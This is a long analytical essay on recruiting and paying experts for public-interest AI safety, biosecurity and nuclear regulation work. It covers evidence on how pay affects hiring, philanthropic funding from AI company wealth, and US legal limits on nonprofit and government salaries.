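A company that makes DNA to order might hire a biologist to investigate orders that could contain part of a dangerous pathogen. If the law requires careful screening, the company has to hire someone, so the biologist adds to safety only by being better at the job than the runner-up. If screening is voluntary, the company might leave the post empty, so a biologist who takes it adds much more. Screening by American companies is closer to voluntary while the government's new screening policy remains overdue.

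However, a buyer refused by one company can try another. Suppose ten companies sell the same kind of DNA and five screen their orders well. If a biologist fixes the screening at a sixth, the buyer can still try the other four. At a nonprofit or a government agency, the same biologist might design a screening method for all ten, although it would help only if the companies adopted it.

If the company hires the biologist to make DNA faster or more cheaply, there is no safety gain, and the loss is whatever the biologist would have contributed to safety elsewhere. That loss may be small for a junior scientist, since biosecurity seems to have plenty of junior candidates. But a virologist who leaves a nonprofit to develop vaccines at a drug company still helps protect people from outbreaks, perhaps more effectively than before.

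### A former regulator at a reactor company

A reviewer who leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a reactor company knows what safety evidence the commission will demand and can find weaknesses in a design before the company applies for a licence. But the company may hire the reviewer to learn how little evidence the commission will accept. Either way, the commission has to replace the reviewer. During the 2025 hiring freeze it usually couldn't, so the work often went to overstretched colleagues or was delayed.

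Two thirds of the employees who left the commission between January 2025 and April 2026 retired. If a 64-year-old reviewer was going to retire anyway, a company job afterwards takes nothing from the commission and keeps the reviewer's knowledge in use. It is a loss only if the offer persuaded the reviewer to retire sooner. The commission hasn't said how many of its retirees now work for reactor companies, or how many of them left early to do so.

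Critics of the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and the industries they oversee, worry more about what staff do before they leave. A reviewer who hopes for a job at a reactor company may go easy on its application. The same hope could make a reviewer stricter, because companies pay for expertise and a demanding review is a chance to show it. A researcher could test which effect is stronger by comparing reviewers' decisions on applications from companies that later hired them with their colleagues' decisions on similar applications.

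Records of where officials go show how common such moves are, but not whether they reduce safety. Most of the Food and Drug Administration inspectors who left their posts, for example, took other jobs at the agency. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former officials and found that the role mostly reinforced their existing careers. A technologist who returned to industry and a civil servant who stayed in government would both fit that pattern. These officials oversaw their own agencies' use of AI and didn't license companies' products, so their careers are little evidence of whether the prospect of a company job makes regulators lenient.

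American law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific case they worked on, such as one reactor's licence application, but it generally doesn't stop them from advising the company behind the scenes. A stricter rule, such as a two-year wait before any job in the industry, would reduce officials' temptation to favour a future employer. It would also make jobs at the regulator less attractive to engineers who want to keep their options open, and the government might have to pay more to fill them.

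## Does higher pay bring in more people, or only raise the price?

When a company job takes an expert away from more useful work, the obvious remedy is for public-interest employers to pay more. The best evidence suggests that a raise usually brings in more people and needn't drive away those who care about the work. But some of the money goes to staff who would have stayed anyway, and when trained people are scarce, employers can end up paying more for the same few people. This evidence comes from development workers, village health workers, nurses and scientists in general, and nobody has tested the question on AI safety researchers, biosecurity experts or nuclear analysts.

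### A random raise in Mexico

In the summer of 2011 the Mexican government set out to hire 350 community development agents to find out which public services some of its poorest municipalities lacked and report back. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) describes how the programme set salaries at random. The programme advertised in 106 towns and villages, offering 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) in 65 of them and 3,750 pesos in the other 41.

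Applicants took a three-hour exam that tested their reasoning and asked about their personality and motives. Those who had seen the higher salary scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on the reasoning test and had earned 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs. They also scored slightly higher on a standard questionnaire about motivation for public service. They were just as likely to have volunteered in the previous year, but about 10 percentage points less likely to have done charity work.

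The programme then drew names at random from the applicants who had passed and tried to offer them jobs. At the lower salary, 42.9 per cent of those selected took the post. At the higher salary, the share was 15.1 percentage points (35 per cent) higher. Few people refused outright at either salary. The main difference was that the programme could still reach more of the candidates for the higher-paid posts three or four weeks after the exam. Some of those it could not reach had presumably found other work, so the programme might have hired them without higher pay by making offers sooner.

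Higher pay also made candidates more willing to take jobs far from home. Among those the programme reached, every extra 10 kilometres between home and the job lowered the acceptance rate by 2.7 percentage points at the lower salary but barely lowered it at the higher one.

Dal Bó and colleagues use these results to estimate the labour supply elasticity, the percentage rise in willing workers for each one per cent rise in pay. The higher salary attracted 26.3 per cent more applicants and raised the share of selected candidates who took the job by 35.2 per cent. A 33 per cent raise would therefore produce about 71 per cent more recruits (1.263 × 1.352 = 1.708), an elasticity of about 2.15.

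However, the rise in applicants was not statistically significant, and without it the elasticity is about 1.1. This lower figure is the better guide for an employer that already has enough good applicants, because extra applicants don't fill any more posts. In the Mexican programme, 2,254 people took the exam for 350 jobs.

### Does money put off the public-spirited?

Candidates who know little about a job may treat its salary as a clue to what the work is like. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, tested this in Uganda with BRAC, a large development charity that was recruiting women as part-time health promoters. Promoters visit households, give health advice and check on pregnant women and new mothers. They also sell medicines and household goods for a small profit. Their earnings vary widely, so BRAC could advertise the same job with very different figures. Some women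 saw a leaflet that mentioned earnings of up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), while others saw "up to 30,000" or "at least 7,000".

The highest advertised earnings attracted about three applicants per vacancy and the lowest about two, according to *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, a summary from J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials. But women who had already volunteered in health care were less likely to apply when they saw the highest figure. In a separate group, seeing that figure made women 6.9 percentage points more likely to think the job put making money ahead of the community's health.

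The women BRAC hired through the high-pay leaflet did fewer checks on mothers. After two years they were 14 percentage points more likely to have quit, which implies about a third had left, compared with a fifth of those recruited with the lowest figure. Deserranno attributes this to the kind of person each leaflet attracted. Disappointment may also have contributed. Deserranno wrote on a World Bank blog that women who saw higher figures expected to earn more, and many probably earned far less than 200,000 shillings.

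An experiment in Zambia had a more encouraging result. IPA's *Recruiting and Motivating Community Health Workers in Zambia* reports that 1,585 people in 48 districts applied for a new government community health post. The advertisements stressed the benefits to the community in some districts and the chance of a career in others. The experiment tested the effect of career prospects rather than salary, but it addressed the same worry.

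*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) found that the career message attracted less public-spirited applicants on average, but only among the less able. The extra applicants at the top were more talented and just as public-spirited, and those were the people the government hired. According to *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*, an earlier version of the study, these recruits made 29 per cent more household visits, and child malnutrition in the areas they served fell by 25 per cent. The first version (Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee, 2014) reported that they were as likely as the other recruits to stay for 18 months.

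Such effects may not appear everywhere. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a later study in Sierra Leone, found that paying health workers incentives and having communities monitor them made a difference, but that changing how the government recruited them did little.

The Ugandan and Zambian results are compatible if the effect of higher pay depends on how well the employer can choose among applicants. In Uganda, a BRAC officer interviewed two or three women and appointed one, and couldn't pick the most committed woman in the village if she hadn't applied. An employer with many applicants and a good way of testing them can turn down mercenary candidates attracted by the pay.

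Public-interest employers that hire AI or biosecurity experts have an advantage over BRAC because candidates usually know what an organization like METR or SecureBio does, so a high salary is unlikely to make them think the work is commercial. But like BRAC, these employers may have only two or three plausible candidates for a senior post. Misjudging the salary is therefore riskier for senior posts than for junior ones, where they have many candidates to choose from.

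### Nurses at veterans' hospitals

Until 1991, the US Department of Veterans Affairs paid its hospital nurses on a national scale, similar to the General Schedule for other federal staff. Its starting wage in San Francisco was $14.00 an hour, while other hospitals there paid $16.30. In Milwaukee it paid $11.65, slightly more than other local hospitals. Congress then ordered each veterans' hospital to match local pay and provided the money to do so. Those in expensive cities had to give large raises, while those already paying above the market gave none.

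*Is There Monopsony in the Labor Market?* (Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs, 2010) uses this law to measure how nurses respond to pay. It compares changes in starting wages and staffing between 1990 and 1992 at 155 veterans' hospitals and 1,179 others nearby. The law was a good test because it raised wages for reasons unrelated to how many nurses wanted work that year. Most of the veterans' hospitals also had vacancies, so they could hire any suitable nurses the raise attracted.

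The raises attracted very few nurses. A hospital that raised its pay by 10 per cent relative to its two nearest competitors gained between 0 and 2 per cent more nurses, an elasticity of about 0.1. Even allowing for statistical error, the main estimates rule out an elasticity above 0.5.

When a veterans' hospital raised nurses' wages by 10 per cent, hospitals within 15 miles raised theirs by about 2 per cent, and those 15 to 30 miles away by about 1 per cent. Beyond 30 miles the effect almost disappeared. Where the veterans' hospital already paid above the market and didn't have to give a raise, its neighbours did not respond. This makes it more likely that the veterans' hospitals' raises, rather than a general shortage of nurses, led other hospitals to raise pay.

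The estimate may be too low. Starting wages probably rose more than experienced nurses' wages, so Staiger and colleagues may have overstated the average nurse's raise. Hospitals might also have offset the raise with less convenient shifts. And some nurses may prefer or dislike working with veterans, whatever the pay. That last possibility makes the study more relevant to nonprofits, whose staff also have reasons besides money for working there.

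### Why supply grows with time

The nurse study covers only two years, and most people can't change jobs as soon as a better offer appears. A nurse may want to finish a training course first. An engineer at a frontier AI company may wait for the next batch of shares, and a scientist moving to a weapons laboratory must wait for a security clearance. Over several years, higher pay can also influence what students study.

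Even without new students, the effect of a raise grows over time. Suppose an employer has 100 staff, loses 20 per cent of them each year and hires 20 replacements. Suppose it then raises pay by 10 per cent, and from then on loses 18 per cent of its staff and hires 22 people each year.

| Time since the raise | Staff | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 104 | 0.4 |
| Three years | 110 | 1.0 |
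| Long run | 122 | 2.2 |

In this example, the employer gains a few people each year until as many leave as join, even though nobody becomes more responsive to pay over time.

Staiger and colleagues cite Daniel Sullivan's study of American hospitals in the early 1980s, which put the elasticity for nurses at 1.26 over one year and 3.85 over three. They think both numbers are too high, because Sullivan relied on changes in how many days patients spent in hospital, which hospitals were deliberately cutting at the time. Even so, the threefold rise between one year and three is what we would expect if the response to pay builds up gradually. Staiger and colleagues also cite Torberg Falch's study of Norwegian teachers, which found an elasticity of 1.4.

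### What one more hire costs

An employer that must raise pay to attract one more person usually has to raise it for existing staff in similar jobs too. Let w be the salary, L the number of staff and ε the elasticity. The wage bill is w × L. One more hire adds the new person's salary, w, plus the raise needed to attract that person multiplied by the number of existing staff:

cost of one more hire = w + L × (change in w per extra hire)

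One extra person is a rise of 1/L in staff. Dividing that by the elasticity gives the necessary rise in pay, 1/(ε × L), or w/(ε × L) in dollars. Multiplied by L people, that comes to w/ε. So:

cost of one more hire = w × (1 + 1/ε)

Suppose a nonprofit employs 20 senior researchers at $400,000 each and wants to hire one more, an increase of 5 per cent. If the elasticity of labour supply is 2, it must raise everyone's pay by 2.5 per cent, or $10,000. Raises for existing staff cost $200,000 and the new salary is $410,000, so the hire costs $610,000 in total. If the elasticity is 0.5, the raise must be 10 per cent, or $40,000. The hire then costs $1.24 million, about two thirds of which goes to existing staff.

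| Elasticity | Basis | Raises for existing staff | Total cost of one more hire at $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Veterans' hospital nurses, two years | $4 million | $4.4 million |
| 0.5 | Illustration | $800,000 | $1.2 million |
| 1.07 | Mexican public workers, acceptance only | $374,000 | $774,000 |
| 2 | Illustration, close to the full Mexican estimate | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| 3.85 | Sullivan's nurses, three years | $104,000 | $504,000 |

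The formula is exact only for very small raises, and it assumes everyone gets the same raise. If the nonprofit could pay the extra hire more without colleagues finding out or objecting, the hire would cost only that person's salary.

The $4.4 million figure is also a poor guide to costs over a career. Staiger and colleagues calculate that if the elasticity stayed at 0.1 forever, a profit-seeking hospital would stop hiring where it did only if a nurse were worth about ten times the wage, which they find implausible. If the hospital could eventually hire as many nurses as it liked at the going wage, and it discounted the future at 5 per cent a year, a nurse would need to be worth only about 50 per cent more than the wage. An employer that judges a raise after twelve months may therefore abandon it before most of the benefit arrives.

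### When research money turns into wages

All these estimates concern a single employer, or one employer and its neighbours. A government or foundation that funds a whole field has a harder problem, because the field can't grow by hiring people who already work in it. If few other trained people are available, the employers that receive the money will spend much of it bidding against one another.

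In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) argued that American research funding raises wages because most research and development spending pays salaries, and the number of scientists responds only slowly to pay. He found that federal research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially those of physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose skills the defence industry wanted. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a column on the study, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such raise, so a general boom in engineering pay probably doesn't explain the increases.

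Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research government spending produced might be 30 to 50 per cent too high. If a research budget that consists entirely of salaries grows by 10 per cent and wages rise by 3 per cent, it pays for only 6.8 per cent more work (1.10 ÷ 1.03 = 1.068). Assuming 10 per cent more work would overstate the gain by almost half. Companies without federal money also had to pay the higher wages, so some of the government's extra research came at the expense of theirs.

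Later evidence from the Netherlands partly supports Goolsbee. The Dutch government gives companies tax relief on the wages of their research staff. Lokshin and Mohnen (2013), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, found that when the share of the wage covered by the scheme rose by 10 per cent, wages rose by about 2 per cent in the short run and 2.4 per cent in the long run. If higher pay had drawn in many new researchers, the long-run effect should have been smaller than the short-run effect. But *How effective are level-based R&D tax credits?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2010) found some evidence that the scheme also led companies to invest more in research.

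The largest test in the life sciences came when Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, an increase of 66 per cent after allowing for rising research costs. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) reports that the number of biology postdocs grew by only 18 per cent, and the number of full-time senior academics in the life sciences by 13 per cent.

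Higher wages can't explain all of that difference, because the budget also pays for equipment and materials, and laboratories can spend more on each project. The average new grant for an individual research project grew from $217,000 in 1997 to $345,000 in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that the extra money increased scientific output, although they had no good way to estimate what would have happened without it.

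Many of the additional postdocs were born abroad, and about half of those had also trained abroad. Immigration therefore let the field grow faster than American universities alone would have allowed. AI safety nonprofits can also recruit internationally. The nuclear weapons laboratories can't, because their staff need clearances that only citizens can get, so a sudden increase in their budgets is more likely to raise wages.

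The NIH budget then stalled, and by 2007 it had lost about a tenth of its real value. Scientists who had trained during the boom had to compete for fewer grants. Freeman and Van Reenen argue that the same money would have achieved more if it had arrived gradually, because trying to build twice as many laboratories at once causes more than twice the disruption. They expect high wages to attract more people eventually, but a student who starts a doctorate in response to a boom may graduate into a slump.

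### Taking staff from other nonprofits

A nonprofit that raises pay and fills its vacancies may have hired people from other employers in the field rather than brought new people into it. In Staiger and colleagues' model for nurses, the total number of nurses is fixed and each chooses between the two closest hospitals. One hospital can gain staff by paying more than its neighbours, but if every hospital doubles its wages, none gains staff.

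Suppose four AI safety nonprofits each employ 20 senior researchers at $400,000 a year. One of them raises pay by 10 per cent and, with an elasticity of 2, grows by 20 per cent to 24 researchers. Its annual wage bill rises by $2.56 million, or $640,000 for each new person. If three of the four recruits came from the other nonprofits, the field has gained only one researcher. Even if the other nonprofits leave those three posts empty and save $1.2 million, the field is paying $1.36 million a year more for that one researcher. If the others had matched the raise at once and nobody had come from outside, funders would have paid $3.2 million a year more for the same 80 people.

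A move between nonprofits may be worthwhile if the researcher does better work in the new job. But a funder will overestimate what its money achieved if it counts the hires at the nonprofit it funds and ignores the other nonprofit's loss.

No study measures how often public-interest employers in these fields take staff from one another, but it clearly can happen. FDA drug inspectors moved to other parts of the agency that offered higher pay, and METR advertises far higher salaries than SecureBio for engineers who could work at either. When a hospital raised pay, the hospitals nearest to it responded most. A nonprofit's nearest competitors are probably other nonprofits and government institutes, which recruit people with similar motives at similar salaries. A frontier AI company that already offers twice as much has no reason to respond to a nonprofit's raise.

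### From nurses and clerks to a few hundred specialists

The effect of a raise depends on how the new salary compares with people's alternatives. The Mexican applicants had earned an average of 4,276 pesos a month in their last jobs, between the two salaries on offer, so for many of them the raise turned the job from a pay cut into a pay rise. Only 14 per cent had a job when they applied, and their average age was 27. These conditions made the raise very likely to work.

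Some biologists and nuclear engineers are in a similar position. SecureBio's midpoint for a metagenomics scientist is $140,000, and a 24 per cent raise would match the median for microbiologists in business. A 13 per cent raise would bring a federal nuclear engineer's pay to the median at a power company. The Mexican estimate is reasonably relevant to raises like these, although scientists with secure jobs may respond less than unemployed graduates did.

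A senior AI researcher with a $1 million company offer would still lose $600,000 a year by joining a nonprofit that raised its offer by a third, from $300,000 to $400,000. Most researchers who would accept $400,000 would probably have accepted $300,000. An elasticity measured from a 33 per cent raise also cannot predict the effect of tripling pay. If the elasticity stayed at 2, tripling pay would bring in nine times as many recruits, which is impossible in a field that may have only a few hundred suitable people.

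METR's experience doesn't settle the matter either. It has raised its advertised pay sharply since 2024 and is still short of staff, but the shortage might have been much worse without the raises.

For senior AI researchers over the next year or so, an elasticity of 0.5 is probably a safer assumption than 2. For mid-career biologists and engineers over several years, 2 is reasonable. Both numbers are guesses based on other occupations. An employer with enough similar vacancies could get a better estimate by choosing its advertised salaries at random, as the Mexican government did. A nonprofit that hires six people a year would need many years to learn anything that way, so several would have to run the experiment together.

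## Can funders close the gaps?

Funders could probably afford to match company pay for several hundred AI safety researchers, which would cost about 1 per cent of the yearly giving from AI wealth in one projection. But most of that wealth belongs to the AI companies' founders and staff, or to the foundation that controls OpenAI, and nonprofits that evaluate those companies have good reason to refuse it. American law also stops funders from topping up most federal salaries. In biosecurity and nuclear policy, the gaps are much cheaper to close, and long-term posts would probably help more than matching company salaries.

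### What funders spend now

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient's chief executive reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50 per cent from 2024, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

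Those totals include global health and farm-animal welfare. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by a member of Coefficient's staff, forecast that about $1 billion from Good Ventures would go to AI grants in 2026. For comparison, 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives a rough guess that philanthropists had spent less than $5 billion in total on AI safety by the middle of that year.

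Some of these grants are already large enough to pay high salaries. In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. That would cover about 70 people for a year at METR's top advertised salary, or 28 at Anthropic's average cost per employee.

### How much AI wealth could reach charities

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in charitable assets. Berger told Smith that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, American philanthropy would gain roughly $40 billion a year, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. So far only Anthropic has listed.

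Berger was more cautious in a debate with the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. He said the range of possible outcomes was much wider than one number suggests, because it depends on the value of two volatile companies. Reich doubted that donors would spend so fast. He said even wealthy people have tended to give only 1 to 1.5 per cent a year, and private foundations have to pay out only 5 per cent. On assets of $400 billion, a 10 per cent rate would produce $40 billion a year, 5 per cent $20 billion and 1.5 per cent $6 billion. The $6 billion figure may be too low, since donors would already have set these assets aside for charity.

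Reich worries most about donor-advised funds. A donor puts shares into such a fund, takes the tax deduction at once and chooses the recipients later, with no deadline. Nonprofits can't rely on this money to hire staff because it may not arrive for decades. Berger replied that these funds pay out about 20 per cent a year on average. Reich put the figure at 15 to 20 per cent but said the average includes accounts that people leave untouched for a lifetime.

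Anthropic's seven founders have made the largest promise. They say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) valued that stake at $100 billion if the company reached $2 trillion. *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026) puts the number of shares after the offering at about 13.4 billion, so at $83 each the stake would be worth about $56 billion.

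Safety nonprofits can't count on much of that fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund may make large donations to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, but the only use the document describes is help with AI's effects on jobs. The board can add another 2 per cent of the shares each time the company's value rises 50 per cent above a baseline. Shareholders still have to approve the plan (Gamboa, *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares*, 2026), and critics regard such pledges as an attempt to win public goodwill.

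Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly hold $232 billion of equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages $44 million each, though a few early employees probably hold much of the total. The company used to match early hires' donations three to one, so a gift of $1 million in shares became $4 million for charity. Anthropic says about half its staff take part in donation matching.

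OpenAI's wealth will come mainly through the OpenAI Foundation. Olson puts the foundation's 26 per cent stake at about $130 billion, which implies a company worth $500 billion. At the $830 billion valuation reported in February 2026, the same stake would be worth $216 billion.

### When the money could arrive

Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders agreed not to sell their shares for a while after the listing. MarketWatch reports when the company will lift these lock-ups.

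| Date | Shares that holders become free to sell |
|---|---|
| First day of trading, November 2026 | Up to 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion |

More shares become available after each set of quarterly results. Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring, so a nonprofit that plans its 2027 budget around these gifts is taking a risk. If many holders sell at once, the share price may also fall before donors can sell or give away their shares.

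The listing could supply staff as well as money. An engineer who has sold $10 million of shares can live on a METR salary, or on none, so leaving is a much smaller financial sacrifice than it would be for a colleague with a mortgage and no savings. If 1% of Anthropic's employees left for public-interest work, that would be 53 people, more than METR's whole staff. Some will prefer to retire, and those with large awards still to come have a strong reason to stay. Still, nonprofits might do well to approach newly wealthy employees in 2027, before spending heavily on raises.

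### Funders compete for staff too

A funder needs people who can judge research plans, and the best candidates often work for the nonprofits it supports. According to Coefficient's recruitment post, a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps over $100 million. Coefficient often hires fewer people than it planned, which leaves money unspent for another year.

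Some readers of the post were unconvinced. One named five organisations, including METR, that could each use another $10 million well, and asked why anyone needed more grantmakers to see that. The author replied that some grantees want other funders, some could use the money but not well enough to beat other grants, and some are waiting for Coefficient to review them. Another reader calculated that the field had only about 28 workers for each grantmaker and suggested that some grantmakers should do the research instead. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that what mattered was how many people could be working in the field if someone funded them. This is a fair answer but hard to test, and Coefficient has an interest in filling its own jobs.

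In *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions*, Sharp sees the same competition across philanthropy. Funders and the social impact teams of AI companies want people with nonprofit experience and are willing to pay them far more than nonprofits can. A grantmaker who used to lead a research team may direct $50 million well, but hiring that person takes away the team's leader and adds to the shortage the funder's grants are supposed to relieve.

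### The cost of matching company pay

A simple estimate takes Anthropic's average cost per employee, subtracts METR's highest advertised salary and multiplies the difference by 500 researchers:

- $1,283,000 − $503,000 = $780,000 each
- $780,000 × 500 = $390 million a year

That is about 39 per cent of what Good Ventures expected to spend on AI grants through Coefficient in 2026, and about 1 per cent of Berger's $40 billion. The expense would recur every year, and the salaries themselves, up to $503,000 each, would cost another $252 million.

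The estimate gives an order of magnitude, not a strict upper limit, because Anthropic's average cost is only a rough guide to what the company would offer a researcher. The table below shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Yearly cost for 500 researchers |
|---|---|
| None | $390 million |
| Nonprofit salary starts at $286,000, the bottom of METR's range | $499 million |
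| Nonprofit salary starts at $150,000 | $567 million |
| Company package is worth $2 million | $748 million |
| Researchers accept 20 per cent less than the company pays | $262 million |
| Company shares are worth half as much | $182 million |

The estimate also assumes that company pay stays fixed. If companies responded by raising pay 10%, matching it would cost funders another $64 million. Hiring is also a constraint, since 500 people is more than 14 times METR's staff. Matching pay could move experienced people out of companies, but it can't increase the supply of experienced people.

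Small nonprofits already face such pay gaps. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* reports that Stella Biderman's colleagues at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that studies and publishes open language models, saw their pay triple or quadruple when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google hired them away. Matching a tripled salary for one employee in ten would increase an organisation's payroll by a fifth, and doing so for all staff would triple it.

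### What American law lets a charity pay

A charity may pay as much as a company if it can justify the amount. Tax law requires its pay to be reasonable, meaning what similar employers would ordinarily pay for similar work in similar circumstances, and the comparison can include businesses. A board that takes three steps gets the benefit of the doubt if the tax authority objects:

1. Members with no stake in the decision approve the pay in advance.
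2. They base it on data about comparable jobs.
3. They record their reasons at the time.

The strictest penalties apply to people with substantial influence over the charity, such as its director. If a director received $1.28 million and the tax authority judged $900,000 reasonable, the director would have to return the extra $380,000 with interest and pay a tax of 25 per cent of the excess, or $95,000. A director who failed to return the excess would owe a further tax of 200 per cent of it. These penalties usually don't apply to ordinary researchers, but a charity whose salaries mainly enrich its staff can still lose its tax exemption.

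Matching the best company offers would also trigger an excise tax. Since 2018 nonprofits have owed 21 per cent of any pay above $1 million a year, at first only for their five highest-paid employees each year and anyone who had been among them before. In 2025 Congress extended the tax to all employees, for tax years beginning after 31 December 2025. Pay for providing medical care remains exempt.

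If a researcher earned $1,283,000 in wages, the nonprofit would owe about $59,000 in tax. For an organisation with 100 such researchers, the first year's tax would have been about $300,000 under the old rule and is $5.9 million under the new one. For all 500 researchers, the tax would add nearly $30 million to the $390 million. It makes very high pay somewhat more expensive, but it wouldn't stop a rich funder from offering it.

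A nonprofit can also pay a retention bonus in stages, as companies do with shares, and the timing affects the tax. Suppose it promises a researcher earning $500,000 a year an extra $2 million in cash for staying four years. If the whole sum becomes due at the end, that year's pay is $2.5 million and the tax is $315,000. If a quarter becomes due each year, annual pay is $1 million and the tax is zero. The second plan gives the researcher less reason to stay all four years, but it makes the promise easier to trust.

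### Paying people who work for the government

Section 209 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for anyone but the government to supplement an executive-branch employee's salary as payment for government work. Both the giver and the recipient can be imprisoned for up to a year, or up to five years if they acted wilfully. A foundation therefore can't close a CAISI scientist's pay gap with a yearly cheque, even for public-spirited reasons.

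In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that the ban did not cover lump sums Boeing had paid to five executives before they took government posts. Ethics rules now generally require a recruit who receives a special payment of more than $10,000 from a former employer to stay out of matters involving that employer for two years. A funder that wanted to make similar payments would need careful legal advice and could expect hostile questions from Congress.

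The best-established lawful route is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets a federal agency borrow staff from universities, state governments, federally funded research centres and some nonprofits. Loans usually last up to two years, extendable by two more, and the person must normally have worked for the home employer for at least 90 days. The two employers agree how to split the salary. For example, a university could lend CAISI a researcher who earns $400,000, with the agency paying $197,200 and the university $202,800. The law permits this because the researcher stays on the university's payroll at a normal salary. A funder can support the university's programme, but a special raise for going to Washington could violate section 209.

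Fellowships use similar arrangements for people without such an employer. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Coefficient has funded, trains people with technical knowledge and supports them in temporary posts at federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Section 209's ban on outside salaries doesn't apply to Congress, which has its own rules for outside fellows. The government can also appoint experts for up to 130 days a year as special government employees, who are exempt from the ban but must still obey conflict-of-interest rules.

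None of these routes fills a permanent post. A borrowed researcher may leave just as a testing programme starts to work, and the agency then has to find a replacement.

### Does the funder gain too much influence?

Politico reported in 2023 that Horizon fellows were working on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies, and that critics objected to the source of the money. The funder, Open Philanthropy, had links to leading AI companies and a strong interest in catastrophic risks. Even without giving instructions, a funder can influence policy by choosing whom to train, because a fellow might steer an office towards those risks and away from, say, biased hiring software.

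In his debate with Berger, Reich describes large-scale philanthropy as a use of private assets for public influence, and thinks it becomes more dangerous when a donor tries to change policy or build up the state. He would accept such projects if they strengthened public institutions and ultimately won approval from voters or a legislature.

Defenders of the fellowships reply that officials choose and supervise the fellows, and that an office without them may have to ask company lobbyists for technical advice. Berger defends philanthropy more broadly in Asterisk, which Coefficient funds, arguing that it can help people whom elections and markets neglect, such as foreigners who need a malaria vaccine. In his conversation with Smith, he adds that safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that experts whom donors train now could later work for regulators.

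The defence makes a persuasive case for expertise, but not for one foundation supplying so much of it. A fund with several unconnected donors would reduce the problem, especially if agencies advertised for the skills they wanted and published who paid for each fellow. Fellows could also stay out of decisions that affect a donor's investments. These rules would be easier to enforce in a fellowship than in an informal network of former grantees.

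### Other ways to spend the same money

Full matching is the most expensive option per person. The table shows roughly how much of each option $10 million would buy, using invented prices for the training and the guarantee.

| Use | What $10 million covers |
|---|---|
| Full matching | 13 researchers for one year, each raised from $503,000 to $1,283,000 |
| Partial raise | An extra $100,000 for 100 people for one year |
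| Job guarantee | A reserve worth a year's pay for 25 people on $400,000 |
| Mid-career training | A paid year for 50 people at $200,000 each |
| Endowment | One post at $500,000 a year, if the fund earns 5 per cent after inflation |

A partial raise works best for people who are close to choosing the public-interest job. If a researcher would join METR for another $80,000, a raise of $100,000 is good value. But employers can't easily identify such people, and modest raises probably have little effect on senior AI researchers. Raising pay only for staff who have job offers from companies gives other staff a reason to seek offers too.

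Guaranteeing researchers' salaries for several years costs less than it appears to, because the funder may never have to pay. Suppose a nonprofit has 20 researchers earning $400,000 a year each and a 10 per cent chance each year of losing its funding. A promise to pay them for two years after such a loss requires a reserve of $16 million, but its expected cost is about $1.6 million a year, the same as a 20 per cent raise. Someone with children and no savings might prefer the guarantee to the raise, though it wouldn't matter to someone leaving a company with $20 million in shares.

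AI safety has many junior candidates but few people who can lead them, so training should focus on potential leaders. Another introductory fellowship would only add more junior candidates. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists two newer programmes that fit the shortage better: M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive, which helps technical people move into policy. A security engineer with 15 years' experience still has to learn about AI safety, but already knows how to run a team. These programmes do risk losing their graduates to frontier AI companies.

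Endowed posts are slow to set up and tie up a lot of capital. At a 5 per cent return, each post that fully matched Anthropic's average pay would need $25.7 million. Endowing 500 would take $12.8 billion, over a tenth of what the founders have pledged. But a holder can criticise the donor's company without risking next year's salary. Endowments are therefore most useful for a few senior evaluators and research directors, whose independence matters most and who are hardest to replace.

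### Resentment inside and between nonprofits

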